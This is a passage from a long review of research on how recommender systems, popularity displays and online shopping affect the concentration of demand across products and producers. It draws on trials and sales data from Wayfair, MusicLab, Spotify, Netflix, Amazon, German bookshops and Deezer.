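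A shop can also recommend searches instead of products. Zheng, Tong and colleagues, in *Recommending What to Search*, studied a food delivery app in Asia that suggested search terms to its users. Purchases rose by 1% to 2% over 30 days, and demand became more varied for individuals and across the market. A suggestion such as "dumplings" still leaves the customer many restaurants to choose from, which may be why the suggestions did not concentrate demand as the Canadian retailer's panels did.

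### Showing how popular each seller is

Even a bestseller list can help some niche sellers if customers can see the numbers behind it. Tucker and Zhang (2011) reasoned in *How Does Popularity Information Affect Choices?* that the same number of customers is more impressive for a seller with narrow appeal.

Suppose a good bridal shop attracts 60% of the couples it suits, and a poor one attracts 20%. A shop with broad appeal suits 50 couples out of 100, so it gets 30 visits if it is good and 10 if it is poor. A shop with narrow appeal suits 20 couples, so it gets 12 visits if it is good and 4 if it is poor. If each shop gets 12 visits, the narrow one is probably good and the broad one is probably poor.

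Tucker and Zhang ran an experiment in 2006 on a website listing wedding businesses in a New England state. For two months, the site ranked bridal shops by number of clicks and displayed the count. It ranked caterers the same way but hid the count, and it kept florists in alphabetical order. Tucker and Zhang treated businesses in small towns as having narrow appeal. Once the site displayed the counts, these businesses received more visits than equally popular ones in large towns.

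This evidence is weaker than that from the other trials. The site randomised three whole categories rather than individual visitors, so something peculiar to bridal shops that summer could have affected the result. Tucker and Zhang also measured clicks, not bookings. The advantage applies only between equally popular sellers, as they acknowledge, and a seller with narrow appeal is less likely to become that popular.

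### Why these trials cannot show which sellers survive

In the trials that randomised shoppers, both groups bought from the same set of sellers. If a chair maker closes, its chairs disappear from both the personalised and the bestseller rankings, so even two years of Wayfair data cannot show whether personalisation keeps small sellers in business.

A partial rollout can also measure a recommender's effect on sales correctly but miss its effect on whether a seller survives. Suppose a niche seller would make 100 sales without a recommender and needs 105 to continue. The recommender raises its sales by 10% among shoppers who see it, but the shop shows it to only a tenth of them. The seller makes 101 sales and closes. If every shopper had seen the recommender, the seller would have made 110 sales and stayed open.

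Showing recommendations to every visitor could instead make concentration worse. Lee and Hosanagar's software recalculated its recommendations every three days using purchases and views from the whole site, where about three quarters of visitors saw no panel, so most of the behaviour it learned from was not a response to its own recommendations. If every visitor saw the panel, the feedback loop could be stronger than any the trial could measure.

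Sellers had little opportunity to respond either. They could not redesign a product in two weeks, and seven hours barely gave them time to notice a change in sales. Wayfair's sellers had more time, but they could see only a product's overall performance, not how much of it came from personalisation. In the simulations by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, sellers responded to recommendations by raising prices, which cancelled most of the benefit to buyers. A short trial would measure the benefit of better matches but end before sellers raised their prices.

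A platform could learn more by introducing a recommender in only some regions or product categories, then following the sellers for several years. It would need many more categories than the wedding site's three, and sellers who depend mainly on one region or category, since a business that sells everywhere would sell both with and without the recommender.

The software in the trial is also dated. Lee and Hosanagar's collaborative filter was typical of 2013, when the company running the trial knew of only two firms, out of several hundred using recommenders, that based them on product descriptions. A system that can interpret descriptions and photographs can recommend a product before its first sale. New and obscure products might therefore fare better with a recommender built in 2026, but the 2013 trial cannot show by how much.

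## Randomised experiments in music and video

In a shop, prices, stock levels and delivery times affect what people buy alongside recommendations. These don't complicate the choice of a free song or a film on a subscription, because trying another one takes only time. Experiments with music and video have also tested newer software than the Canadian retailer's, and one group of researchers used songs to measure how much of a hit's success is luck, which no shop trial had done.

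### Parallel worlds with the same 48 songs

The charts record only one history for each song, so they cannot show whether a hit would succeed a second time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several markets with the same songs at once. Their website, MusicLab, offered free downloads of 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly young Americans.

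About a fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, in random order. The experiment randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs, similar visitors and zero downloads, so if a song did well in one world and badly in another, the reason had to be chance, magnified by people following one another.

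Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the counts appeared next to songs arranged randomly in a grid. The second time, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that, with the grid, a visitor had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. With the ranked list, these chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

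Downloads became more unequal as a result. In the grid experiment, the Gini coefficient was 0.24 among people who saw no counts, and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds with counts. In the ranked-list experiment, it was 0.19 without counts and between 0.45 and 0.56 with them. Every ranked-list world with counts was therefore more unequal than any grid world.

The counts did not much change how many songs people downloaded. In the grid experiment, people who saw the counts downloaded 1.2 songs each, against 1.1 for those who did not. In the ranked-list experiment, the figures were 1.4 and 1.5. A song that lost a large part of its share therefore lost downloads too. At the Canadian retailer, by contrast, total purchases rose, which made up for some of the lost share.

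Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability by comparing each song's market share across worlds. Suppose a song gets 6% of downloads in one world, 2% in another and 1% in a third. The gaps between pairs of worlds are 4, 5 and 1 percentage points, so the song's unpredictability is the average, 3.3 points. With eight worlds there are 28 pairs, and the overall figure is the average over all 48 songs. The researchers repeatedly split the group who saw no counts into random halves and compared the songs' market shares between them.

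Success was less predictable when people could see the counts. Unpredictability was also about 50% higher with the ranked list than with the grid, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but the others could have almost any level of success. Salganik and Watts calculated that someone who knew how popular every song was when people couldn't see the counts could predict market shares in a ranked-list world with only 16% less error than someone who guessed that every song would have an equal share.

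In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed some of their 12,207 participants a reversed ranking of the songs' popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real. The best songs eventually recovered, however, and Van de Rijt's 2022 reanalysis of the original MusicLab data found that popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal as downloads accumulated. This correction is good for listeners, but it may come too late for a band that needs income this year.

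Salganik and Watts ran a third MusicLab experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants. The ranked list again made downloads more unequal, but outcomes seemed more predictable than before. These participants listened to about twice as many songs each, which may have stopped good songs from going unheard. They also had different tastes. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier ranked-list worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. If both audiences had shared one chart, the younger listeners' choices could have hidden the song from the people most likely to enjoy it.

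Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets because MusicLab had no radio, critics or advertising, and a visitor could look through all 48 titles in a minute. On the other hand, they compared the download counts with a random list that gave no information, and few real shops offer so little.

### Language models in the same market

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with language models in place of people. Each simulated listener had an age, other personal details and favourite genres. The listener picked four of 48 newly written songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

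Seeing the counts shifted the models' choices further from their independent judgement than it had shifted people's. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of market shares, the models' average shift was about nine times the human shift with a random order, and four times with a ranked list. The models' mistakes were also less likely to correct themselves. But the models varied widely. With the ranked list, GPT-5 shifted about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, shifted more than eight times as far. More capable models generally followed the crowd less, so the leading models of late 2026, which Hashemi and colleagues did not test, may do better.

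The comparison with people is loose because the models read lyrics instead of hearing music, had to choose exactly four songs, and shared a market only with copies of themselves. Still, it suggests that seeing sales figures could affect a shopping agent's choices more than it would affect its owner's.

### Personal suggestions against bestsellers on Spotify

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, tested personalised lists, whereas everyone in a MusicLab world saw the same counts. They studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, the app's home screen showed these users a row of ten podcasts. For one group, a neural network chose the ten using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users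 of the same gender, age bracket and country.

The control group's lists were therefore partly tailored. There could have been around 200 of them, given six age brackets and 17 countries. A single bestseller list would probably have concentrated listening more, so this trial may understate the difference between personal suggestions and an ordinary chart.

Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed by 28.90%, from about 7.7 to 9.9 per 100 users. All of the growth came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer.

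Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity by how evenly a person's listening was spread over 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime. Their measure, Shannon entropy, is 0 for someone who listens to one category, 0.69 for an even split between two and 1.10 for an even split among three. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, entropy was 11.51% lower for those given personalised suggestions. Holtz and colleagues estimated that personalisation also narrowed the listening of people who would have streamed podcasts either way. Some of the gap could still have arisen because personalisation drew in extra listeners who tried only one show.

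Aggregate diversity rose by 5.96%. Here the term refers to how much each listener's mix of categories differs from the average listener's mix, which is not what it means in most of the shop trials. If every comedy fan played the same comedy show and every crime fan played the same crime show, the two groups' mixes would differ greatly even though two podcasts had the whole market.

Holtz and colleagues also measured how streams were distributed across podcasts. Among the top 1,000, the Gini coefficient of streams fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so listening was spread more evenly. The calculation excludes all podcasts below the top 1,000, including the most obscure. Popular shows did not necessarily lose streams, because total streams rose so much that a podcast could lose up to 22% of its share without losing any.

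The effects shrank quickly after the trial, but this is weak evidence about how long they would have lasted, because Spotify first removed the row and then, in late May, gave everyone the personalised version. The row also disappeared for anyone who had played or followed a podcast, so the trial mainly tested how to get people started with podcasts.

### A better recommender at Netflix

Unlike the Spotify experiment, which replaced a popularity list with personal suggestions, the Netflix experiment gave both groups personal suggestions and varied only their quality. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, followed 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other received every improvement that Netflix released during the trial, including new training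 methods and changes to how the software weighted plays and ratings. None of the changes targeted titles by popularity.

The improvements spread both recommendations and viewing over more titles, lowering the HHI by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Aridor and colleagues divided the catalogue into the most-played 5% of titles, the next 45% (the middle tail) and the bottom half. Demand moved from the top group to the middle tail, while demand for the bottom half barely changed. Bar-Isaac and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that easier search would cause products in the middle to lose share.

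The shift in viewing was small. A 1.2% fall in the HHI is like adding two or three titles to a market of 200 equally popular ones. But the shift came from only two months of routine engineering. If each later round of improvements had a similar effect, the total after several years could be substantial, although the trial cannot show whether they would.

Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, and the average subscriber played 1.2% more distinct titles. Individual and aggregate diversity therefore both increased, unlike in the Spotify trial. But the two trials measured individual diversity differently, and someone can watch more titles without watching more kinds of title.

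Total plays grew by 0.62%, and the bottom half of the catalogue kept roughly the same share of them. A niche title would therefore have gained about six plays for every thousand it already had, an increase that would rarely determine whether anyone could afford to make another.

All the authors worked at Netflix, which benefits from evidence that its recommender helps both viewers and a broad range of producers. Random assignment on this scale makes the main figures credible, but a company that runs such tests regularly can choose which ones to publish.

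The setting limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar title, whereas someone buying an unfamiliar dining chair risks money. Netflix has also licensed or commissioned everything in its catalogue, so even its least-watched film has passed a selection process that most podcasts never go through. Aridor and colleagues expect similar results in markets such as music, books and social media, where people consume without paying each time, provided that the platform has enough data on moderately popular products.

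### Why better inference reaches the middle first

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which a title's value to a viewer is its general popularity plus an adjustment for that viewer's taste. The recommender has exact figures for popularity but must estimate taste from viewing data, which are plentiful for hits and scarce for niche titles. When it has little information about a title, it shrinks the estimate towards zero. If tastes have a standard deviation of 1, it multiplies the estimate by *a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the amount of information it has about the title. A better algorithm extracts more information from the same data, which raises *a* by the same proportion for every title.

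For example, suppose a hit has a popularity of 2, a moderately popular title 1 and a niche title 0, and that *a* is 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. One viewer would value the moderate title at 2.5, and another would value the niche title at 2.5. Both would value the hit at 2, so neither should be shown it. If the data point to the right tastes, the recommender gives these scores:

| Information extracted from the data | Hit | Moderate title, for its fan | Niche title, for its fan |
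| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original amount | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.23 |
| 3 times as much | 2.00 | 2.13 | 0.58 |
| 50 times as much | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.08 |

The recommender shows each viewer the title with the highest score. At first, both viewers get the hit. With three times as much information, the fan of the moderate title gets the right suggestion, but the fan of the niche title still gets the hit until the system extracts at least 40 times as much. There are also fewer fans of niche titles, so fewer plays shift away from the hit even when the recommender starts to find them.

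The model also accounts for the increase in viewing. Some people close the app when they see a hit they do not want, and some of them would watch a title that suited them if the recommender suggested one. These extra plays need not be especially satisfying. In the trial, subscribers watched more titles for at least 30 minutes or to the end, but these titles made up a slightly smaller share of everything they started.

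The main version of the model assumes that the middle tail gains most from better technology. The calculation above comes from an appendix that justifies this assumption for systems of intermediate quality. The trial's results are therefore consistent with the explanation but do not prove it. A stronger test would compare equally popular titles with different amounts of data, such as new releases and older films. If the explanation is right, new releases should gain more from a better algorithm.

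### What Netflix's recommendations are worth

The Netflix trial compared two good recommenders, so it cannot show the effect of having a recommender at all. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated that effect with a statistical model of the choices that about 2 million American subscribers made among roughly 7,000 titles. They then simulated replacing the current recommender with three alternatives. One was matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that Netflix used about ten years earlier. It predicts what people will like by inferring a limited number of underlying tastes from their past choices.

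| Replacement | Chance of watching anything that day | HHI | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Of the three, random suggestions are the closest to having no recommender. Compared with them, the current system raises the chance of watching something by about 19% and the HHI, a measure of concentration, by less than 3%. On these estimates, most titles whose share falls slightly under the current system still gain viewers.

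The older collaborative filter concentrates viewing almost as much as a bestseller list does, which adds to the doubts about relying on the 2013 trial. But the comparison may overstate the current system's advantage, because Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation rather than the one Netflix ran.

A bestseller list would give the biggest titles much more of the viewing, so concentration would rise sharply as measured by the HHI. It would barely change as measured by the Gini coefficient, probably because most of the 7,000 titles have few viewers under any system.

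Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people so often watch what Netflix recommends to them. They compared viewers who received a recommendation for a title with average viewers who did not. About 51% of the difference in viewing arose because Netflix had picked people who were already more likely to watch the title. Another 42% arose because those people responded more strongly to the recommendation than an average viewer would, and only 7% was the effect the recommendation would have had on an average viewer. The extra response was greatest for moderately popular titles. Hits appeal to almost everyone, so targeting adds little, while the least popular titles may be too niche to target well.

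To check the model, Netflix ran a randomised experiment that showed some categories of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they did watch. This supports the model's account of moderate changes, but replacing the whole recommender is a much larger change. The study shares several authors with the 2026 trial, and most of them had a financial stake in Netflix, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

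### One list for everyone, or one for each person

Popularity counts and personal recommendations both use other people's past choices. Popularity counts direct everyone to the same products, while personal recommendations do so only when the system cannot tell people apart.

Suppose 100 listeners belong to ten equal groups, each with a different favourite song. With no recommendations, everyone plays their favourite. If the site recommends a song, half of those who see the recommendation follow it, and the rest play their favourite. A personalised system recommends each group's favourite to the groups whose tastes it recognises, and the hit to everyone else.

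| What the site recommends | Plays of the hit | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 0.10 |
| Personal picks, with eight groups recognised | 20 | 0.115 |
| Personal picks, with six groups recognised | 30 | 0.15 |
| The hit, to everyone | 55 | 0.325 |

Adding a personalised recommender that recognises six groups concentrates listening, as the Canadian retailer's panels did. Replacing a bestseller list with the same recommender spreads listening out, as at Spotify, and so does improving the recommender until it recognises eight groups, as at Netflix. The three trials' results can therefore all be correct, even though they seem to conflict.

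Like Fleder and Hosanagar's two-product market, this example leaves out discovery. If many listeners had never heard of the song they would like best, a good recommender could spread listening more widely than no recommender. A bestseller list would still send them to the most popular song, and MusicLab suggests that luck would help decide which song became the hit.

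## Sales and listening records from books, shops and music

The trials at Wayfair, Spotify and Netflix each changed only one feature, and only for some customers. Ordinary sales and listening records cover longer periods and larger parts of a market. But when people move from a bookshop to a website, the catalogue gets much larger, a search box makes any title easy to find, and software starts recommending products, all at the same time. Any of these changes could produce a longer tail online.

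Suppose a bookshop has 100 customers. Seventy want books that it stocks. The other 30 each want a different obscure title that it doesn't stock, so they buy a bestseller instead. If all 100 move to a website, those 30 can search for the titles they want, and obscure books rise from zero to 30% of sales. The website then adds a recommender, which persuades five of the 30 to buy a bestseller. A comparison of the bookshop with the website and its recommender would show obscure books rising from zero to 25% of sales, even though the recommender reduced their sales.

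Pappalardo and colleagues warn that it is hard to establish causes from studies of this kind, which have no control group, without other evidence. The studies below differ mainly in how many rival explanations they can rule out.

### Estimating Amazon's tail from sales ranks

Amazon does not publish how many copies each book sells, but it shows each book's sales rank, with 1 for the bestseller. Brynjolfsson, Smith and Hu (2003), in *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy*, estimated the size of Amazon's tail by converting ranks into copies sold. They fitted a power law to 901 weekly observations of books' ranks and sales from 2000. On their estimates, sales fall by about 45% each time the rank number doubles. A book ranked 1,000th sells about 91 copies a week, one ranked 10,000th sells 12, and one ranked 100,000th sells 1.6.

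Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that books ranked below 100,000th made up 39% of Amazon's sales. That cut-off is roughly the number of titles a large bookshop stocks, and Amazon listed 23 times as many titles as a typical Barnes & Noble superstore. They estimated that in 2000 the extra choice was worth between $731 million and $1.03 billion to buyers, beyond what they paid for the books. That was at least five times the benefit from online competition and lower prices.

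The 39% figure is probably too high. *A Longer Tail?* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith, 2009) used ten weeks of sales from the summer of 2008, covering 1,598 titles from one large publisher. Some ranked below 5 millionth, whereas no book in the earlier sample ranked as low as 1 millionth. In the new data, sales fell faster among obscure books than a straight line implies. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues let the line bend, they estimated the niche share in 2008 at 36.7%. The old method would have given 82.57% on the same data.

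Much of the problem comes from weeks with no sales. The old method uses the logarithm of sales, and zero has no logarithm, so it discards every week in which a book sold nothing. In the 2008 data that removed more than half of the observations. A book that sells one copy every five weeks averages 0.2 copies a week, but the method keeps only the week with a sale and counts it as 1. The published equations give these weekly sales:

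| Amazon sales rank | Old method (straight line) | New method (line that bends) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 138 | 653 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 108 |
| 100,000 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The two methods produce the same sales estimate only at the cut-off. The straight line greatly underestimates sales of hits and greatly overestimates sales of obscure books.

Music sales have prompted a similar dispute. The Register's *The Long Fail* (2008) reported that economists had examined tens of millions of music transactions and found that they fit a log-normal curve almost perfectly, rather than a power law. A log-normal curve also bends downwards, so the most obscure tracks sell less than a power law would predict.

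The figures of 39% and 36.7% come from different methods, so they cannot show whether Amazon's tail grew or shrank. For a fairer comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues picked 901 observations from 2008 with about the same ranks as those from 2000, and fitted a straight line to each set. Books ranked below about 15,000th sold more copies in 2008 than books of the same rank had in 2000, while those ranked higher sold fewer, which suggests a longer tail. However, the line for 2008 explained only 31% of the variation in log sales, compared with 80% for 2000, so the size of the change is uncertain.

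The value of niche books to buyers had grown at least fivefold by 2008, to between $3.93 billion and $5.04 billion. Most of that growth could have happened without any change in buyers' tastes. According to the figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, the book industry's revenue rose from $24.6 billion to $37.3 billion, and the internet's share of purchases rose from 6% to between 21% and 30%. Online book sales therefore grew fivefold to eightfold, enough to account for the whole increase.

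None of these estimates includes a comparison case without a recommender. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list recommendations as one possible cause of a growing tail, alongside search tools, reviews, readers who develop a taste for niche books, and publishers who produce more of them. They also mention factors that could shrink the tail, such as the arrival of more mainstream customers. The sales data cannot separate the effects of any of these factors.

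### The same clothes on a website and in a catalogue

Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester (2011), in *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail*, studied a clothing retailer that offered the same assortment through a website and a printed catalogue. Sales were less concentrated on the website, and a larger selection cannot explain the difference because both channels sold the same products. They attribute part of the internet's long tail to easier search. Someone who wants a green corduroy skirt can look for one directly online instead of turning the pages of a catalogue, where large photographs draw attention to other products.

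Bar-Isaac and colleagues' model predicts the opposite when sellers keep their designs, but it assumes buyers visit sellers in random order. A search box takes a buyer straight to an unusual product, whereas better search in the model only makes each random visit easier.

The main confounder is that customers choose how to shop. People who order online may already have had more unusual tastes, in which case they would have bought more unusual clothes from the catalogue too. The website also offers search and recommendations together. Shoppers who used these tools tended to buy more niche products, but people who already want something unusual have more reason to search. The study is fairly good evidence that a larger selection of products is not the only cause of a longer tail, but much weaker evidence about the effect of recommenders.

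### Amazon's links between books

In 2007, each book's page on Amazon had links recommending five other books that its buyers had often bought. In *Recommendation Networks and the Long Tail of Electronic Commerce*, Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan mapped these links among more than 250,000 books on 28 days. They compared over 200 categories, such as chemistry and web development, to see whether sales were more even in those that received more traffic from the links.

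They could not observe the traffic, so they estimated it with PageRank, the measure Google originally used to rank web pages. A book's PageRank is the long-run chance that a shopper is on its page, if the shopper clicks on links at random and occasionally jumps to a random book. Each page passes on its score in equal parts to the pages it links to, so a book can score highly by having many links to it, or a few from high-scoring books.

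Links even out sales if the traffic they bring is spread more evenly than existing sales. Suppose a hit sells 90 copies and a niche book sells 10, and links then bring the hit 30 more sales and the niche book 20. The niche book's share doubles from 10% to 20%, even though the links bring the hit more sales. At Amazon, the correlation between a book's PageRank and its demand averaged only 0.03, so the links seemed to spread attention much more evenly than sales.

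Categories with a higher average PageRank had more even sales. Doubling the average was associated with a Gini coefficient about 18% lower, for example 0.61 instead of 0.75. At 0.61, the top fifth of titles would earn about 60% of revenue instead of 75%, and the bottom fifth about 3% instead of 2%.

Few categories differ by that much, though. The standard deviation of average PageRank was 13% of its mean. A category 13% above the mean would have a Gini coefficient about 3% lower, or 0.71 instead of the typical 0.73. The association also shrank by more than half once Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan allowed for lasting differences between categories. They describe the remaining association as an 11% fall in the Gini coefficient for each doubling, but their estimate works out at about 7%.

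The biggest difficulty is that Amazon built the links from purchases, so the way people buy books in a category can shape its links as well as be shaped by them. Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan say that they found associations, not causes. The software that collected the links started at a popular book and followed them from page to page, so it could not find a book that no other book linked to. The researchers also inferred sales from ranks by assuming a power law, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found to exaggerate sales of obscure books.

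In Lee and Hosanagar's randomised trial, the same kind of panel made sales more concentrated. The trial is better evidence than the Amazon study of what happens when a shop adds a panel, because every Amazon category already had links and the study could compare only categories that got more or less traffic from them.

### German bestsellers and the middle tail

*Tales of Tails* (Lüke, 2024) compared online shops, bookshop chains and independent bookshops in Germany, using weekly sales of about 50,000 top-selling titles from 2011 to 2018. A few bestsellers dominated sales both online and offline, and the long tail made up a negligible part. Moderately popular books mattered more online and in independent shops than in chains, which relied more on bestsellers.

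This conflicts with the Amazon estimates less than it seems. The German book trade association, the Börsenverein (2018), put the number of available titles at roughly 2 million, so Lüke's sample covers about the top 2.5%. In the Amazon estimates, a book counted as niche only if it ranked below 100,000th. Lüke's list of 50,000 top sellers would contain few such books, if any, so it could hardly show them selling well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues complained in 2010 that researchers lacked consistent measures of the long tail, and that lack could easily mislead here. The finding about the middle tail is more secure, because Lüke's data include middle-tail books.

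The small independent bookshops had limited shelves and usually no recommender, yet they sold a broader mix than the chains, including more older titles. Booksellers who choose their own stock, or customers who like browsing it, can evidently produce a middle tail without software. Recommenders may therefore contribute less to the online middle tail than they appear to.

Price is an unlikely explanation, because German law requires every shop to charge the same price for a new book. The main confounder is again differences between customers. Lüke concludes that customers' preferences differ by type of shop and that one type of shop is only a limited substitute for another. If so, a reader who moved from a chain to a website might not buy what existing online customers buy.

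That caveat has become more important since the data ended. Germany's online book trade grew by 29.5% between 2019 and 2023, according to the International Trade Administration's *Germany Publishing*. The newer online customers may have had more mainstream tastes, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought might happen at Amazon. Krug (2025), in *Hooked on thrillers*, reports that more than half of the titles sold in Germany are now over a year old, but this is weak evidence about the tail, since a classic or a school text can sell heavily for decades.

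### What people play after they start streaming

Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018), in *Changing Their Tune*, studied what happened when people switched from buying songs and albums to a streaming subscription, which makes it free to try an unfamiliar band. Their data, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Spotify Broadens Your Musical Tastes*, were more than two years of listening histories from an online service that records what its members play on iTunes, Windows Media Player, Spotify and other software. Because the service covered both old and new players, the researchers could distinguish extra listening from listening that had moved from one player to another.

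The effects faded somewhat, but Datta and colleagues found that after half a year people who had switched still played substantially more music, and more varied music. These listeners also discovered more new music and played their favourite discoveries more often. *Racing past the Billboard* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, adds that artists outside the top 100, and even outside the top 500, gained exposure. Listening therefore appears to have widened both for individuals and across artists. However, people also used services such as iTunes less, so more plays did not necessarily mean more income for a band.

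A subscription gives listeners a huge catalogue, a recommender and the freedom to try more music at no extra charge, so the study cannot separate their effects. The tracking service also recommended music to its members, so these listeners already had a recommender before they switched. The change in their listening is therefore more likely to come from no longer paying for each song or album than from gaining algorithmic suggestions. The results may also be biased if people tend to subscribe just as they are becoming more interested in music. People who let a service log everything they play are also probably keener listeners than most.

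### Songs people choose and songs a service suggests

Researchers can study a recommender's effects more directly by comparing listening within a single service. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify users in July 2019. (The lead author is Ashton Anderson, not Chris Anderson, who wrote *The Long Tail*.) They separated "organic" listening, such as songs people searched for or saved, from "programmed" listening, such as personalised playlists and automatic radio stations.

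Anderson and colleagues used a measure of variety that accounts for how different the songs are. On most measures, a person who plays two Beatles songs equally often is as varied as someone who alternates between funk and Gregorian chant. The researchers used more than 850 million playlists to place every song on a mathematical map, where songs that often appear in the same playlists lie close together. They then calculated how similar each person's plays were, on average, to the centre of that person's listening. A lower score means more varied listening. Someone whose songs all point in the same direction on the map scores 1, and someone who splits their time evenly between two unrelated songs scores about 0.71.

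For most people, organic listening was much more varied than programmed listening. People whose listening became more varied over time also tended to shift from programmed to organic listening. The second finding is stronger because it comes from tracking the same people, but a new interest in jazz could lead someone both to broaden their listening and to use the search box more.

People also use suggestions for particular purposes. Someone who puts on a playlist for running wants similar songs, and would probably want them from a hand-made playlist too. The measure may also exaggerate the gap. If Spotify's software picks songs that lie close together on a map like the one the measure uses, its playlists will almost automatically score as narrow. The comparison is also of individual diversity, which can fall even while listening across the whole service becomes more diverse.

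Among Spotify users who played similar numbers of songs, those who listened to a wider variety of music were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service and up to 35 points more likely to become paying subscribers. This might give a platform a commercial reason to encourage variety, though devoted music fans could be more likely both to explore and to pay.

Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the guides*, separated playlists put together by a service's editors from songs picked by its algorithms. The Spotify study by Anderson and colleagues had counted both curated playlists and playlists personalised by software as programmed listening. Villermet and colleagues examined about 51 million plays during 2019 by 8,639 paying subscribers to Deezer, a French streaming service. The subscribers chose 79% of these plays themselves, algorithms supplied 14%, and editors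 7%.

Villermet and colleagues divided artists into four groups by popularity, so that each group accounted for a quarter of all plays. The top group contained just 73 artists and the bottom group more than 160,000. Their figures imply roughly the following split for each kind of listening:

| Artists | Chosen by the listener | Picked by algorithm | Picked by editors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 73 | 26% | 16% | 31% |
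| Next 319 | 24% | 28% | 31% |
| Next 1,462 | 24% | 31% | 19% |
| All others | 25% | 26% | 19% |

The biggest stars got a smaller share of algorithmic plays than of plays that listeners chose themselves, while popular artists got a larger share of editorial plays. The most obscure artists got about the same share of algorithmic plays as of listeners' own choices. Artists in the middle did better with algorithms, as titles in the middle did in the later Netflix trial.

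Villermet and colleagues also sorted subscribers into four types by how they found their music. Those who relied on algorithms played fewer popular artists overall, while those who relied on editors played more. Subscribers who chose almost everything themselves, about 62% of the sample, played slightly more of both the biggest stars and the least known artists. Algorithmic suggestions drew every type towards less popular artists, though the effect was weakest for those who relied on editors.

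These highly self-directed subscribers also repeated songs the most. On average, 28% of their plays in a given hour of the day, counted over the year, were of songs they had not already played at that hour, compared with 38% to 41% for the other types. This need not contradict the Spotify finding that self-directed listening is more varied, because Spotify's measure is based on how different the songs are from one another and Deezer's on how often they are repeated. Someone who replays the same 50 favourites from many genres would count as varied on the first measure and repetitive on the second.

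The Deezer figures are also confounded. Subscribers chose when to use each kind of suggestion, so the table cannot show what they would have played without the suggestions. The algorithm's influence on obscure artists could also be larger than its share of plays, because if it introduces someone to a song and they save it, every later play from their own collection counts as self-directed.

Editors need not favour stars, either. Villermet and colleagues also collected playlists from 39 French radio stations. Of the stations for which they give a full breakdown, one devoted 82% of its plays to artists in the least popular group and another only 7%. Two publicly funded stations, FIP and France Musique, repeated songs less than any of the four types of subscriber. A service could presumably hire editors to make playlists that help lesser-known musicians.

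## Which producers enter, earn and disappear

The trials at Wayfair, Spotify and Netflix measured how people divided their spending or time among existing products. A producer's survival also depends on whether it can afford to start and whether its income covers its costs for long enough to make another product. Few studies follow producers through those stages. The closest evidence comes from periods when making and distributing products became much cheaper, as happened with music after 1999 and books after 2022.

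### When nobody can pick the hits

When records are expensive to make, labels release only those they expect to sell well. Cheaper production allows less promising records to be released too. If labels could forecast perfectly, each of these additional records would sell worse than the weakest record already on sale, and listeners would gain little. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) argue that labels forecast badly, so some of the records they would have turned down become hits. They compare cheaper entry to taking more draws from an urn.

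Suppose nine songs would sell 100, 60, 40, 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 thousand copies, and a label can afford to release three. With perfect foresight it releases the top three, which sell 200,000. When costs fall and the other six come out, they add only 41,000. A label with ordinary judgement might instead pick the songs that sell 100,000, 20,000 and 3,000. The six it rejected would then add 118,000, because they include the second and third biggest hits. (This ignores the sales that songs take from one another.)

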